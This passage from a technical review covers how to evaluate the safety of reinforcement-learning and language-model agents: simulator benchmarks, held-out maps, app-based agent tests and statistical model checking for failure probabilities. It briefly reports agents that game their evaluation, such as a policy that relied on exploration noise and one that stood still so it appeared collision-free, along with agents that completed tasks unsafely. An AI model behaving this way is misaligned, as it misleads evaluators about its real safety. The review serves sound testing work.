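| FOCOPS | bounds cost and the size of each update | 6 | 83% |

The last column needs careful interpretation. Constrained methods aim for the limit and often end up slightly above or below it. On the easiest navigation task, P3O counts as unsafe with an average cost of 25.2, just over the limit, and so does PPO with 100.4. Some methods also meet the limit without earning any reward. In the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk with most of its feet off the ground, PPO-Lagrangian stayed well within the limit but had a reward of zero. The ranking by reward can also change with training settings. On a block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, well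 past FOCOPS, while barely affecting its cost.

Difficulty levels also allow a curriculum, in which the agent learns an easy version of a task before a hard one. Tomilin and colleagues kept the total number of training steps the same but divided them equally among their three levels. On the hardest level, this improved results for a walking robot crossing a path of hazards and for a humanoid under a low ceiling, but not for the navigation task. They also tried starting from a policy that had learned the task without regard to cost. When a robot arm had to reach past hazards, every method except FOCOPS then exceeded the cost limit, so unsafe behavior learned early can be hard to train away.

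Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physical parameters, such as friction, mass or sensor delay, rather than the difficulty of the task. The simulator draws new values for each run, and the policy has to do well across all of them. Luo and colleagues cite changes in friction and in visual texture as typical differences between a simulator and reality. Designers hope that the real values will fall within the simulated range. Since the agent usually can't observe the parameters, it must either behave cautiously in every run or work out from the early part of a run what conditions it faces.

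An average over random worlds can hide large differences in risk between them. If the failure rate of the brakes varies evenly between 10% and 30% from run to run, the car that brakes twice crashes in 4.3% of runs on average, but its crash probability is 1% in the best worlds and 9% in the worst. Training a policy for a good average does little to improve the worst worlds if they are rare, which is why SPiDR, a method for moving policies from simulator to robot, makes the cost constraint more pessimistic where outcomes differ more between the random worlds. Engineers also choose the range, and if they widen it to make training more robust, they should not assume that it describes how often each condition occurs in use.

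### Unsafe acts during training and afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error will try some unsafe actions. Leike and colleagues trained two agents in a gridworld where a robot must cross an island without touching water. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, which a test of the finished policies would not have shown.

Ray and colleagues therefore recommend three figures: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. They expect that for some problems, especially those that involve people, good simulators will be too hard to build and engineers will train agents in the real world instead. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) go further in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, saying that most real-world applications require safety during training,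 and give drones in unknown surroundings as an example.

An agent's safety cost during training can differ widely from that of the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far the cost exceeded the limit, averaged over training. For P3O on the humanoid with a speed limit, the average excess was more than the limit itself, which was 25 per run, although the finished policy stayed within it. Training lasted 500 million steps, or at least 250,000 runs, so the humanoid accumulated over six million points of cost above the limit. In a simulator, the only expense of these violations is electricity. On two other tasks, every method they tracked noticeably exceeded the limit during training, because the agent had to find out which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it.

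If a policy trains entirely in simulation and then stops learning, its violations during training don't count toward the violation probability. The violation rate during training matters if the agent learns on real equipment or keeps learning after deployment. It can also mislead about the finished policy, because agents act partly at random while they explore. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that had to choose between two boxes while an opponent guessed its choice. The agent learned to walk into a wall and let the random moves of exploration pick a box. This strategy worked until the training schedule had removed nearly all the randomness, after which it performed poorly. A safety test should use the same amount of randomness in the agent's actions as the deployed version will have.

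### Familiar and held-out conditions

A simulator can test an agent on a different map from the one it trained on. In another gridworld, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test moves the bridge up or down by one cell. Reaching the goal is worth about 40 points, but on the changed map Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents walked into the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

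Leike and colleagues point out that the test would be much easier for an agent trained on many different lava maps. Domain randomisation therefore has a drawback, because a condition included in training can no longer test how the agent responds to something unfamiliar. The driving simulator MetaDrive lets experimenters train a policy on varied maps and keep others for testing. It builds the maps from blocks such as curves, ramps, intersections and roundabouts, and adds traffic of a chosen density. Its developers found that training on more maps improved driving on unseen ones. The unseen maps still come from the same generator, so they provide only weak evidence of how a policy would handle a kind of junction that the generator can't build.

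Moving a bridge or adding a new type of junction changes the scenario distribution, so a test on these held-out conditions measures a different violation probability from a test on familiar ones. Averaging the two probabilities would be a mistake without knowing how often each set of conditions will occur.

With language models, the experimenter can't be sure what is new to the agent, because descriptions of a published test may be in its training data. Çağatan and Zhao dealt with this by giving their models only the grid, their own symbol and the available moves, without describing the task or its rewards. But a model may then fail because it doesn't know the goal. When they told a second Qwen model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told.

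### Simulated apps for language-model agents

The same controls apply to agents that use a computer on someone's behalf. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six simple applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose entire content and appearance are set in editable text files. Every run starts from a fresh copy of those files. A task counts as complete only if the full state of the apps matches the target. An agent that adds the right appointment but also deletes another therefore fails, though it would pass a check for the new appointment alone.

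Ullrich and colleagues gave seven agents 15 easy tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, under eight variations of the apps. Four changed the appearance, for example to a dark theme or an awkward font. The other four changed the content, with long, misleading or hostile descriptions or a German translation. Across more than 10,000 runs, the average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version of the apps. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20%. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app irrelevant to the task in 3% of runs by default and in 40–45% when the content was long or hostile.

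Each average rests on only three seeds per task, but a fall from 63% to 4% is too large to be noise. The agents date from 2025 and newer models may perform better, but the method of testing across several versions of the apps still applies. For most of these agents, repeated runs in a single version would have made performance look much steadier than it was. No single variation was the worst for every model, since the German version helped some and hurt others. OpenApps measures task success, which is only part of safety, and it changes one factor at a time, so it may miss the effects of combined changes.

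Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, measured success and safety together. They took workable tasks from existing simulators of websites, Android phones, household robots and robot arms, and had GPT-5 rewrite them so that each contained a realistic risk, such as leaking private data. No user or third party in these tasks has bad intentions. The result is 1,312 tasks, each of which begins from a fresh snapshot of the system so that damage from one test can't affect the next. Four of the results, in per cent of tasks, show the range:

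| Agent and setting | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Failed safely | Failed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, websites | 9.6 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview, phone | 19.2 | 7.5 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5, planning for a household robot | 24.8 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 28.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, robot arm | 35.2 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 25.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT had the highest rate of safe completion among the 13 agents, at 35.2%. GPT-5 completed a far larger share of its household tasks, but about 62% of those completions involved something unsafe. The phone agent, a model from 2023, looks safest overall at 79%, mostly because it failed before it could do any harm. Li, Lin and colleagues also found that the results depend on when safety is checked. One Qwen model satisfied 74% of the safety conditions that applied at the end of a household task but only 9% of those that applied during the task.

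Every task was written to contain a risk, so these percentages don't show how often an office assistant would leak data in a normal week. GPT-5 also wrote the tasks, served as one of the judges and was one of the agents tested. Part of the scoring used fixed rules, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Detail, speed and control

Realistic simulators tend to be slow and hard to adjust. Ullrich and colleagues note that a full copy of a real website can need more than 100 gigabytes of memory, while OpenApps needs less than 10 megabytes. Such copies are also complex, which makes it difficult to change one feature without affecting others, so explanations of why an agent failed tend to rest on anecdotes. BeSafe-Bench accepts these drawbacks to provide working websites and phones, while OpenApps is less realistic and omits long tasks but allows thousands of controlled variations.

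The gridworlds are at the far end of this scale. Leike and colleagues defend them as a minimum check, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves in a tiny grid is unlikely to behave well somewhere more complicated. They acknowledge that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

Faster simulators can also be less physically detailed. The engine behind CRAX does not yet support every type of collision in the original MuJoCo, so it can't simulate some accidents. To measure the effect of changing engines, Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run under the same speed limit in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium. Both policies ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost close to the limit of 25, but the robot in CRAX learned in about half as many steps and exceeded that limit by less during training. The training programs also differed slightly, so the physics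 may not be the only cause.

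## Estimating the probability of failure from repeated runs

Any set of simulator runs is only a sample of the possible runs. Statistical model checking (SMC) uses such a sample to estimate or test the probability that a formally stated property holds, with a stated error and confidence. Researchers call this deep statistical model checking (DSMC) when the runs come from a neural-network policy acting in an MDP.

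### From runs to an estimate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the unsafe event so that every finished run either contains it or does not, for example "the car crashes within 100 steps".
2. Fix the policy and draw k independent runs from the scenario distribution.
3. Mark each run 1 if it contains the event and 0 if it does not.
4. Report the share of 1s with an interval around it, or decide whether the violation probability is below a limit.

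Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, treat each mark as the toss of a coin that comes up "violation" with an unknown probability p. The number of violations f among k runs then follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(f violations) = [k! / (f! (k − f)!)] × p^f × (1 − p)^(k − f).

The number of states does not appear in this formula, so it doesn't affect how many runs a given precision requires. A Racetrack map with 200 cells and one with 200 million need the same number of runs, although each run on the larger map may take longer. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that memory use doesn't grow with the number of states either. The program only has to store the current run and a running count, so SMC can handle models with billions of states.

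The formula requires independent runs. If four processors start from the same random seed, they produce four copies of the same 250 runs, so a batch of 1,000 contains only 250 distinct runs. Parallel testing can also bias the sample. Crashes tend to end runs early, so an engineer who runs many simulators at once and keeps the first 1,000 runs to finish will collect too many crashes.

SMC also needs a complete policy. Legay and Delahaye warn that SMC does not work on models with open choices. According to D'Argenio and colleagues, many SMC programs fill such gaps by choosing actions at random. An analyst who forgot to connect the policy to such a program would get a precise estimate for an agent that acts at random. For the braking car, choosing at random among the three actions in the table gives a crash probability of about 61%, compared with 4% for the policy that brakes twice.

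Finally, each run must give a definite answer. This is easy with a fixed horizon but harder for a property with no time limit. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that has only ever shown tails. The probability that it *eventually* shows heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, and no finite number of tails can show which is the case. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) avoids this problem by assuming a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

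The statistics behind SMC go back to Wald (1945), whose *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* set out how to choose between two hypotheses while the data are still arriving. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, applied Wald's test to model checking, the branch of computer science that checks systems against formally stated properties. Earlier methods calculated probabilities from a full model and became impractical for systems with complicated timing, whereas theirs needed only a way to generate sample runs. Hérault et al. (2004) presented APMC, a tool that estimates a probability instead of testing it against a limit, and used it on a model of 500 dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about processes that compete for shared resources.

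### How many runs an estimate needs

The simplest formula for the number of runs rests on an inequality that Okamoto proved for yes-or-no outcomes in 1959 and Hoeffding published in a more general form in 1963. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, state it as

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error and 1 − δ is the confidence. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) ≈ 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,444.4, so the estimate needs 18,445 runs. Precision is expensive, because halving the error takes four times as many runs. Confidence is cheaper, since going from 95% to 99% raises the number only to 26,492.

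The formula is popular because it works for every p and lets the experimenter set the number of runs in advance. *RECREG* (2026), a method that checks an agent's proposed actions during learning, uses it in this way. Its proof allows an error of ε′/2 for the sampling step, so the formula gives 2 ln(2/δ)/ε′² simulated paths.

Hoeffding's bound is wasteful, however, because it makes no use of the observed share of violations. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, does. With f violations in k runs, its upper end is the value of p at which f or fewer violations would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which f or more would have probability δ/2. In closed form it is

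[ B(δ/2; f, k − f + 1), B(1 − δ/2; f + 1, k − f) ],

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. Most statistics software can calculate this directly.

For 40 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 2.9% to 5.4%. Hoeffding's bound gives an error of 4.3 percentage points either way, so the interval is zero to 8.3%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when half of all runs crash, but even then it needs only 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's bound. Budde and colleagues conclude that nobody should use Hoeffding's bound to estimate probabilities. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reach a similar conclusion about statistical model checking (SMC) methods that estimate every transition probability in a model. Nearly all of those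 methods used Hoeffding's bound.

The average cost of a run is harder to estimate than the probability of a violation. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if every run's cost lies between known limits a and b, but the number of runs needed grows by a factor of (b − a)². In the Safety-Gymnasium running tasks, a run has up to 1,000 steps, and each step can add one point of cost. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 1.84 million runs to guarantee an estimate within one point of the true average at 95% confidence.

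For a fixed batch of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution of costs. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the measured share of runs above a cost limit is within 4.3 percentage points of the true share, simultaneously for all limits. Evaluators can therefore use the same runs to bound both Pr(C > 25) and Pr(C > 100) without further correction. The inequality also gives a confidence interval for the average cost that is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

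### When no run fails

A careful policy may get through the whole test without a violation. The estimate is then zero, but the true probability need not be. A policy with violation probability p completes n runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. To support the statement "p is at most p*" with confidence 1 − δ, this chance must be no greater than δ when p = p*, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p*).

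To show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1%, we need 459 runs without a failure, since ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2. At 95% confidence, 299 are enough. For a small limit p* on the probability of failure, 95% confidence takes about 3/p* failure-free runs, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by making failures more frequent in the sample and correcting the estimate for the change.

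This bound is one-sided because, with zero failures, only the upper limit needs to be calculated. A standard Clopper-Pearson interval allots half of δ to each side, so its upper limit is slightly higher. Evaluators should state which they used, since after 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.30% for the one-sided bound and 0.37% for the two-sided interval.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 0.2% of runs is five times safer than the 1% limit requires, but it has a 60% chance of failing at least once in 459 runs. The tester can plan for this by choosing in advance the number of runs n and the number of failures c that the policy may have. Legay and Delahaye call this pair a single sampling plan. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed for the same limit and confidence from 459 to 662. The tester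 has to choose c before seeing the results, because extending the test to 662 runs only after a failure in the first 459 would give a bad policy two chances to pass.

"99% confidence" means that a policy above the limit passes at most 1% of the time. It does not mean that a policy that passes has a 99% chance of being safe. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 policies, of which 990 fail in 1% of runs and ten fail in 0.01%. About ten of the first group and nine or ten of the second will complete 459 runs without failing, so around half of the policies that pass are ones the test was meant to reject.

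### Deciding while the runs come in

A test with a fixed number of runs can waste effort. If five of the first 20 runs end in a crash, another 400 are hardly needed to determine whether the crash probability is below 1%. Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this by evaluating the evidence after every run and stopping as soon as it is strong enough to reach a decision.

The tester first chooses a value p_S at which a policy is clearly safe enough and a higher value p_U at which it clearly is not. After m runs with d violations, the test compares how well the two values explain the results:

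L = [ p_U^d (1 − p_U)^(m − d) ] / [ p_S^d (1 − p_S)^(m − d) ].

The test declares the policy unsafe if L ≥ (1 − β)/α and safe if L ≤ β/(1 − α), and otherwise requires another run. Here α is the permitted probability of rejecting a safe policy, and β is the permitted probability of accepting an unsafe one. The early papers by Younes and Simmons and by Legay and Delahaye print the two rules the wrong way round, so anyone programming the test from them should be careful.

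With p_S = 1%, p_U = 3% and α = β = 5%, the two thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Each violation multiplies L by 3, and each run without one multiplies it by about 0.98. If there are no violations, L falls below 1/19 after 145 runs and the policy passes. Each violation delays the pass by about 55 runs, and three violations within the first 20 runs are enough to reject the policy. By a standard approximation, the test takes an average of about 290 runs if the true probability is 1% and about 200 if it is 3%. A fixed-size test with the same error probabilities needs about 520.

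The test gives no guarantee when the true failure probability is between 1% and 3%. Younes and Simmons call this range the indifference region, because the tester is assumed to accept either answer there. The range can't have zero width, because no test with a finite number of runs can reliably separate failure probabilities arbitrarily close to 2% on either side. The tester therefore has to decide how much worse than the target a policy may be before accepting it becomes a serious mistake.

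Wald's thresholds are also slightly approximate. Legay and Delahaye give an example with requested error rates of α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, for which the theory guarantees only that the actual rates are at most 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, the actual rates were at most 0.175 and 0.082, both below the requested rates.

None of this helps if the runs already exist, as with the log of a robot no longer in service. For such cases, *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) proposed reporting a p-value, the probability of results at least this good if the system were over the limit. A log with five violations in 1,000 runs, checked against a limit of 1%, has a p-value of about 0.07, which suggests the system is within the limit but is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Legay and Delahaye report that Younes later showed this solution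 to be incorrect and proposed another.

### Sound and unsound intervals

A 95% confidence interval for the failure probability p should contain p in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals do so for every possible p. Many common methods reach 95% only on average over all values of p and fall short for some, including the small probabilities that matter most in safety testing.

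The textbook normal interval for a probability is

p̂ ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / k ),

where p̂ is the observed share of violations and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 crashes in 1,000 runs it extends from 2.8% to 5.2%, close to the Clopper-Pearson interval. With no crashes, however, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point [0, 0]. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so more than a third of such tests would end with the apparent certainty that it never fails.

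Confidence intervals can also contain the true average less often than stated when an outcome is rare but has a large effect on the average. Budde and colleagues built a small model with a large reward that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average. The nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average in only about 39% of repetitions. Most batches of 500 runs never included the large reward, so the calculation underestimated how much the results could vary.

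They also measured how often the intervals contain the right answer, using 44 cases from a public collection of verification models and repeating each analysis 5,000 times at a nominal 95% confidence level. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the normal interval contained the right answer in 94.6% of repetitions on average, but in only 90.8% for the worst case. The Chow-Robbins method, which keeps adding runs until the normal interval is narrow enough, averaged 93.7% and fell to 72.3% for the worst case. The sound methods never fell below 95%. These cases concern average rewards rather than violation probabilities. Most of the shortfalls are modest, but the user cannot tell from the output whether a particular analysis has a large one.

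Chow-Robbins fails because its stopping rule depends on the width of the interval, which in turn depends on the results so far. A lucky streak narrows the interval and ends the test when the estimate is too low. Budde and colleagues show that replacing the normal interval with Clopper-Pearson after every run does not solve this. One sound alternative is to calculate the number of runs needed for the worst case in advance. Another is to allocate part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate, then use that estimate to plan the remaining runs.

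The unsound methods have practical advantages. They need fewer runs, and most scientific fields use them. For an average cost with no known upper limit, no sound method works from the runs alone. If failures are common and the sample is large, the choice between sound and unsound methods makes little difference.

### PyDSMC: evaluating agents in ordinary simulators

Much reinforcement learning research does not use such intervals. Researchers commonly judge an agent by its training curve, a plot of the reward it collected during training. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Python tool of the same name, designed to make proper estimates easier. The tool works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, the field's standard programming interface between agents and simulators.

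A PyDSMC user chooses a property, such as total reward, run length or the probability of reaching the goal, or writes a function that scores a run in some other way. The user then sets either a target error or a limit on time or the number of runs. PyDSMC chooses the statistical method based on whether the score is yes-or-no, whether it has known limits, whether the error is absolute or relative, and whether the user wants a sound method. If the user doesn't say whether the method should be sound, the tool picks an unsound one. The default target error is 5% of the value being estimated, which is demanding for rare events. Estimating a 1% crash probability to that precision takes about 150,000 runs.

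Gros and colleagues first used the tool to check training curves. They trained agents on Racetrack, on a small grid world with obstacles and on a simulated running robot, and at every stage of training they measured the current policy with separate evaluation runs. The training curves mostly fell outside the 95% intervals from these runs. They also peaked at different times from the evaluation results, so an engineer who kept the policy with the best training score would have deployed one well below the best available.

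The differences arise partly from the random moves the agent makes to explore. Each point on the curve is also estimated from only a few runs, and the policy keeps changing during those runs. Gros and colleagues found cases where the curve was accurate, but they describe these as rare and say they had to look for them. They also note that evaluating at every stage takes a lot of computation and may not be practical for slow simulators.

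The final evaluations covered eight tasks. In one, from a collection of grid worlds called Minigrid, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles that move at random. It had an average discounted reward of only 0.14, which could mean that it kept crashing. The other measurements point to a different problem:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 49% |
| Collided with an obstacle | 0% |
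| Average length of a run | 112 steps |
| Average reward without discounting | 0.25 |

Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stands still until time runs out. The reported figures are consistent with this. If every unsuccessful run lasted the full 144 steps, the successful ones must have averaged about 79 steps for the overall average to be 112. Reaching the goal in 79 steps earns a reward of about 0.51, and with 49% of runs successful, the average reward would be 0.25, as reported. In about half of the runs, the agent is safe only because it stands still.

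The collision estimate also shows the problem with normal intervals. PyDSMC reported an interval of [0, 0] for the collision probability and listed 1,000 runs as enough for it to converge. Stopping there would have been reasonable for the requested precision of 2.5 percentage points, but the interval would have been wrong, because zero collisions in 1,000 runs are consistent with a probability of up to about 0.37% by Clopper-Pearson. The evaluation continued to about 249,000 runs because a sound estimate of the reward needed that many. If none of those runs contained a collision, the upper limit falls to about 0.0015%, which is strong evidence of safety and more useful than [0, 0].

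A second result raises a question about the reward limits that sound methods depend on. In a simplified driving task, the paper gives the range of a run's total reward as −100 to 150, yet reports an average of 208.79. This average is possible because the listed rewards allow a maximum of 250, with 100 for passing all the intermediate goals and 150 for finishing. The agent finished 84% of its runs, which by itself would contribute about 210 to the average.

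The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If 150 is only an error in the text, the results are unaffected. If the program also used it, the stated confidence has no basis for this task, because EBStop, the sound method chosen for the reward, assumes that every result lies within the limits. An average above the supposed maximum is easy to spot, but a limit only slightly too low could go unnoticed. The 8% crash probability for the same task is not affected, since a yes-or-no result always lies between 0 and 1.

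### Testing again and again

The guarantees so far apply to one test of one policy, but engineers usually test a policy, retrain it when it fails and test it again. A policy with a violation probability of 1% has about a 1% chance of passing the 459-run test. If the engineers try 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The chance is the same if they test one such policy 50 times with new seeds and report only the best result.

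The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted error among the tests. With 50 tests and a total error of 1%, each test may have an error of 0.02%, which raises the number of failure-free runs from 459 to 848. This works even if the tests are related. If they are independent, the Šidák correction allows slightly more error per test and requires 847 runs. D'Argenio and colleagues, who have to evaluate thousands of policies at once, use the Bonferroni correction because it is easier to divide the error unevenly with it. If the number of tests isn't known in advance, the first test can use half of the permitted error, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, so that the total never exceeds the limit.

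Choosing the best of many policies has a similar effect on estimates. If 50 versions of a policy all crash in 4% of runs and each gets 1,000 test runs, the lowest measured crash rate will typically be about 2.7%. Reporting that rate for the selected version would understate its risk by a third. The same bias can arise when engineers evaluate a policy repeatedly during training and keep the best version. Estimating the selected policy's crash rate only from a new batch of runs removes the bias.

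The binomial formula also assumes that the policy was fixed before the test runs were drawn. If engineers retrain a policy on the scenarios in which it crashed and then test it on the same seeds, passing every test shows only that it has learned those scenarios.

Checking the results of a single test several times causes the same problem. Kueffner and colleagues examined SMC methods that collect some runs, calculate an interval, and collect more runs if the interval is too wide. Most of the earlier works they reviewed use the full permitted error probability at every check, which invalidates their proofs. They compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. With some intervals and stopping rules, a tester who keeps collecting runs can be certain of eventually getting an interval that excludes the true value. Wald's test avoids the problem because its thresholds allow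 for a check after every run. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which give intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks them.

### Which programs do this

Some SMC programs require a formal model, such as an MDP, written in a special language. These include UPPAAL SMC, modes and PRISM, which offers three estimation methods and Wald's test. MoGym and COOL-MC connect neural networks to such models. MoGym uses modes to estimate probabilities from runs, while COOL-MC uses the program Storm to calculate them.

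The other group treats the simulator as a black box. PyDSMC requires the Gymnasium interface. MultiVeStA requires a simulator that can restart with a given seed, advance by one step, and return the value of the quantity of interest. The table lists the method each program usually uses to estimate a probability to a requested precision. All entries except PyDSMC's come from the survey by Budde and colleagues.

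| Program | Input | Default method | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | formal model | Student's t interval, recalculated until narrow enough | no |
| UPPAAL SMC | formal model | Clopper-Pearson, recalculated until narrow enough | no |
| modes | formal model | Clopper-Pearson, number of runs fixed in advance | yes |
| MultiVeStA | any simulator with the three operations | Chow-Robbins | no |
| PyDSMC | any Gymnasium simulator | normal interval, recalculated until narrow enough | no |

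Of the ten surveyed tools that could work to a given precision, only two used a sound method by default, and both used the Hoeffding bound, which requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues then changed the default in the tool modes, which one of them helps to develop. The survey dates from 2024, and other tools may have changed since. PyDSMC users can get a sound method by setting one option.

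Black-box tools can also handle simulations that would be impractical to write as a formal model. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used MultiVeStA on a simulation of residential segregation in which a language model made one resident's judgements about its neighbours. They compared the share of satisfied residents with and without the language model and found no change in the simulation's behaviour, but the version with the language model ran far more slowly. This limits SMC for agents built on language models, because the 459 runs of a zero-failure test take seconds in Racetrack but can be expensive when every step calls a large model.

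## Finding the situations in which a trained policy fails

A violation probability averages over every starting state in the scenario distribution, so it can be low even if the policy usually fails from a small region of those states. Suppose a car is equally likely to start in any of 100 cells. From 95 of them it crashes in 1% of runs, and from the other five in 61%. Its overall crash probability is 4%, the same as that of a car that crashes in 4% of runs from every cell. The car with evenly spread crashes may need better brakes, while the car with five bad cells needs more training in those cells and will crash in most runs if its operator moves the starting point to one of them.

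In 1,000 ordinary test runs, about 30 of the roughly 40 crashes would come from the five bad cells, so a tester who recorded the starting cells would notice which ones were bad. Milder problems are harder to find this way because each cell gets only about ten runs. A cell with a 10% crash probability has a 35% chance of no crashes in ten runs.

### A separate estimate for every cell

DSMC can avoid this problem by repeating the whole estimate from each starting cell. Researchers at the German centre CPEC presented the method on Racetrack in 2020, and Gros and colleagues added a large scaling study in 2022. For each free cell on the track, the program works as follows:

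1. It places the car in the cell with zero velocity.
2. At every step, it gives the network 15 numbers: the car's position and velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal.
3. It applies the network's chosen acceleration, which fails with probability 0.2, and moves the car.
4. It ends the run when the car crashes or reaches the goal, or after 10,000 steps.
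5. It repeats the run until the estimated probability has an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence.

The program treats the network as a black box, using its outputs without analysing its weights, so the same program can also test a decision tree or a hand-written controller. The result is a heat map of the track in which each cell's colour shows the probability of crashing, or of reaching the goal, from a standing start in that cell.

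For each of three tracks, Gros and colleagues mapped the crash probability of the best network they had trained. On the smallest track, Barto-small, the probability was mostly below 0.1, though it was higher in the left turn just before the goal. On the other two, Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the track. Crashes generally became more likely with distance from the goal, since a longer drive gives the car more chances to crash.

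*On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, describes Barto-big differently, with crash probabilities mostly below 0.1. Klauck compared the crash map with the map of goal probabilities and found that many runs from the first half of this track neither crash nor reach the goal, because the network chooses an unavailable action or the car drives in circles. The two accounts conflict on how often the car crashes on Barto-big, but Klauck's comparison is a good reason to draw both maps, because a crash map alone doesn't distinguish a stuck car from a safe one.

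The colours can also make the estimates look more precise than they are. Klauck's maps use different colours for crash probabilities below 0.002 and below 0.01, but an error of 0.01 is too large to support that distinction. The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, so on a track with 400 free cells, up to 20 estimates could be expected to be off by more than 0.01. These errors hardly matter when looking for a region where half of all runs crash, but a claim that no cell exceeds a safety limit would need the Bonferroni correction.

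### Unavoidable risk and avoidable mistakes

A high crash probability is not always the network's fault. No policy can get the braking car's crash probability below 0.04, and on a more slippery road the minimum is higher. Subtracting the minimum from a policy's crash probability leaves the part that a better policy could avoid:

| Chance that braking fails | Best policy (brakes twice) | Coasts, then brakes | Avoidable part |
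|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On the more slippery road, the coasting car crashes in half of its runs, but half of those crashes would also happen under the best policy.

Gros and colleagues made this comparison for a whole track. They took a network trained on Barto-big with a 20% chance of action failure and tested it with a 50% chance. They measured the probability of reaching the goal without a crash, so a car that stayed still would not count as a success. They then removed the network from the model and used a model checker to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve from each cell.

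Even the optimal policy could not always reach the goal, so some failures were unavoidable. But the network matched the optimal policy only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere. Klauck also noticed that the extra slipping helped in a small area near the start. The probability of reaching the goal from there rose from below 25% to between 25% and 50%, because failed actions carried the car out of a region where the network had learned to stop or drive in circles.

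Some of the gap between the network and the optimum may come from unfamiliar conditions or a different objective rather than poor learning. The optimal policy is calculated for a 50% failure rate and only has to reach the goal, whereas the network was trained at 20% and also earned more reward for arriving quickly. Retraining the network at 50% would help separate these causes. The comparison also requires a complete model small enough to calculate the optimum exactly, which most robot simulators don't provide.

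### Faults that the training curve missed

Gros and colleagues used the same maps to examine two decisions about training, one of which was when to stop. On Barto-big, the training reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 runs, reaching its highest value at 90,000, so an engineer going by the training curve would keep the later network. The maps show that the extra training raised the average probability of reaching the goal but created an area near the start where the probability fell below 0.25. Judging the networks by their average goal probability instead of reward would not have exposed this problem, because the average had also improved.

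The other decision was where to start the training runs. The Ring track has two routes to the goal. When every run began on the start line, the car happened to find the lower route first. Training then strongly favoured that route, and the network never learned to drive in the upper part of the track. A network whose training runs started from random cells did learn to drive there.

How much the gap matters depends on the scenario distribution. A car that always begins on the start line and keeps to the lower route may never enter the upper part. If something blocks the lower route, or the operator starts the car elsewhere, the network has to drive where it has learned almost nothing. CPEC also notes that such maps can show when a network prefers one of two equivalent routes, which may prompt an engineer to test the other.

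### The cost of a full map

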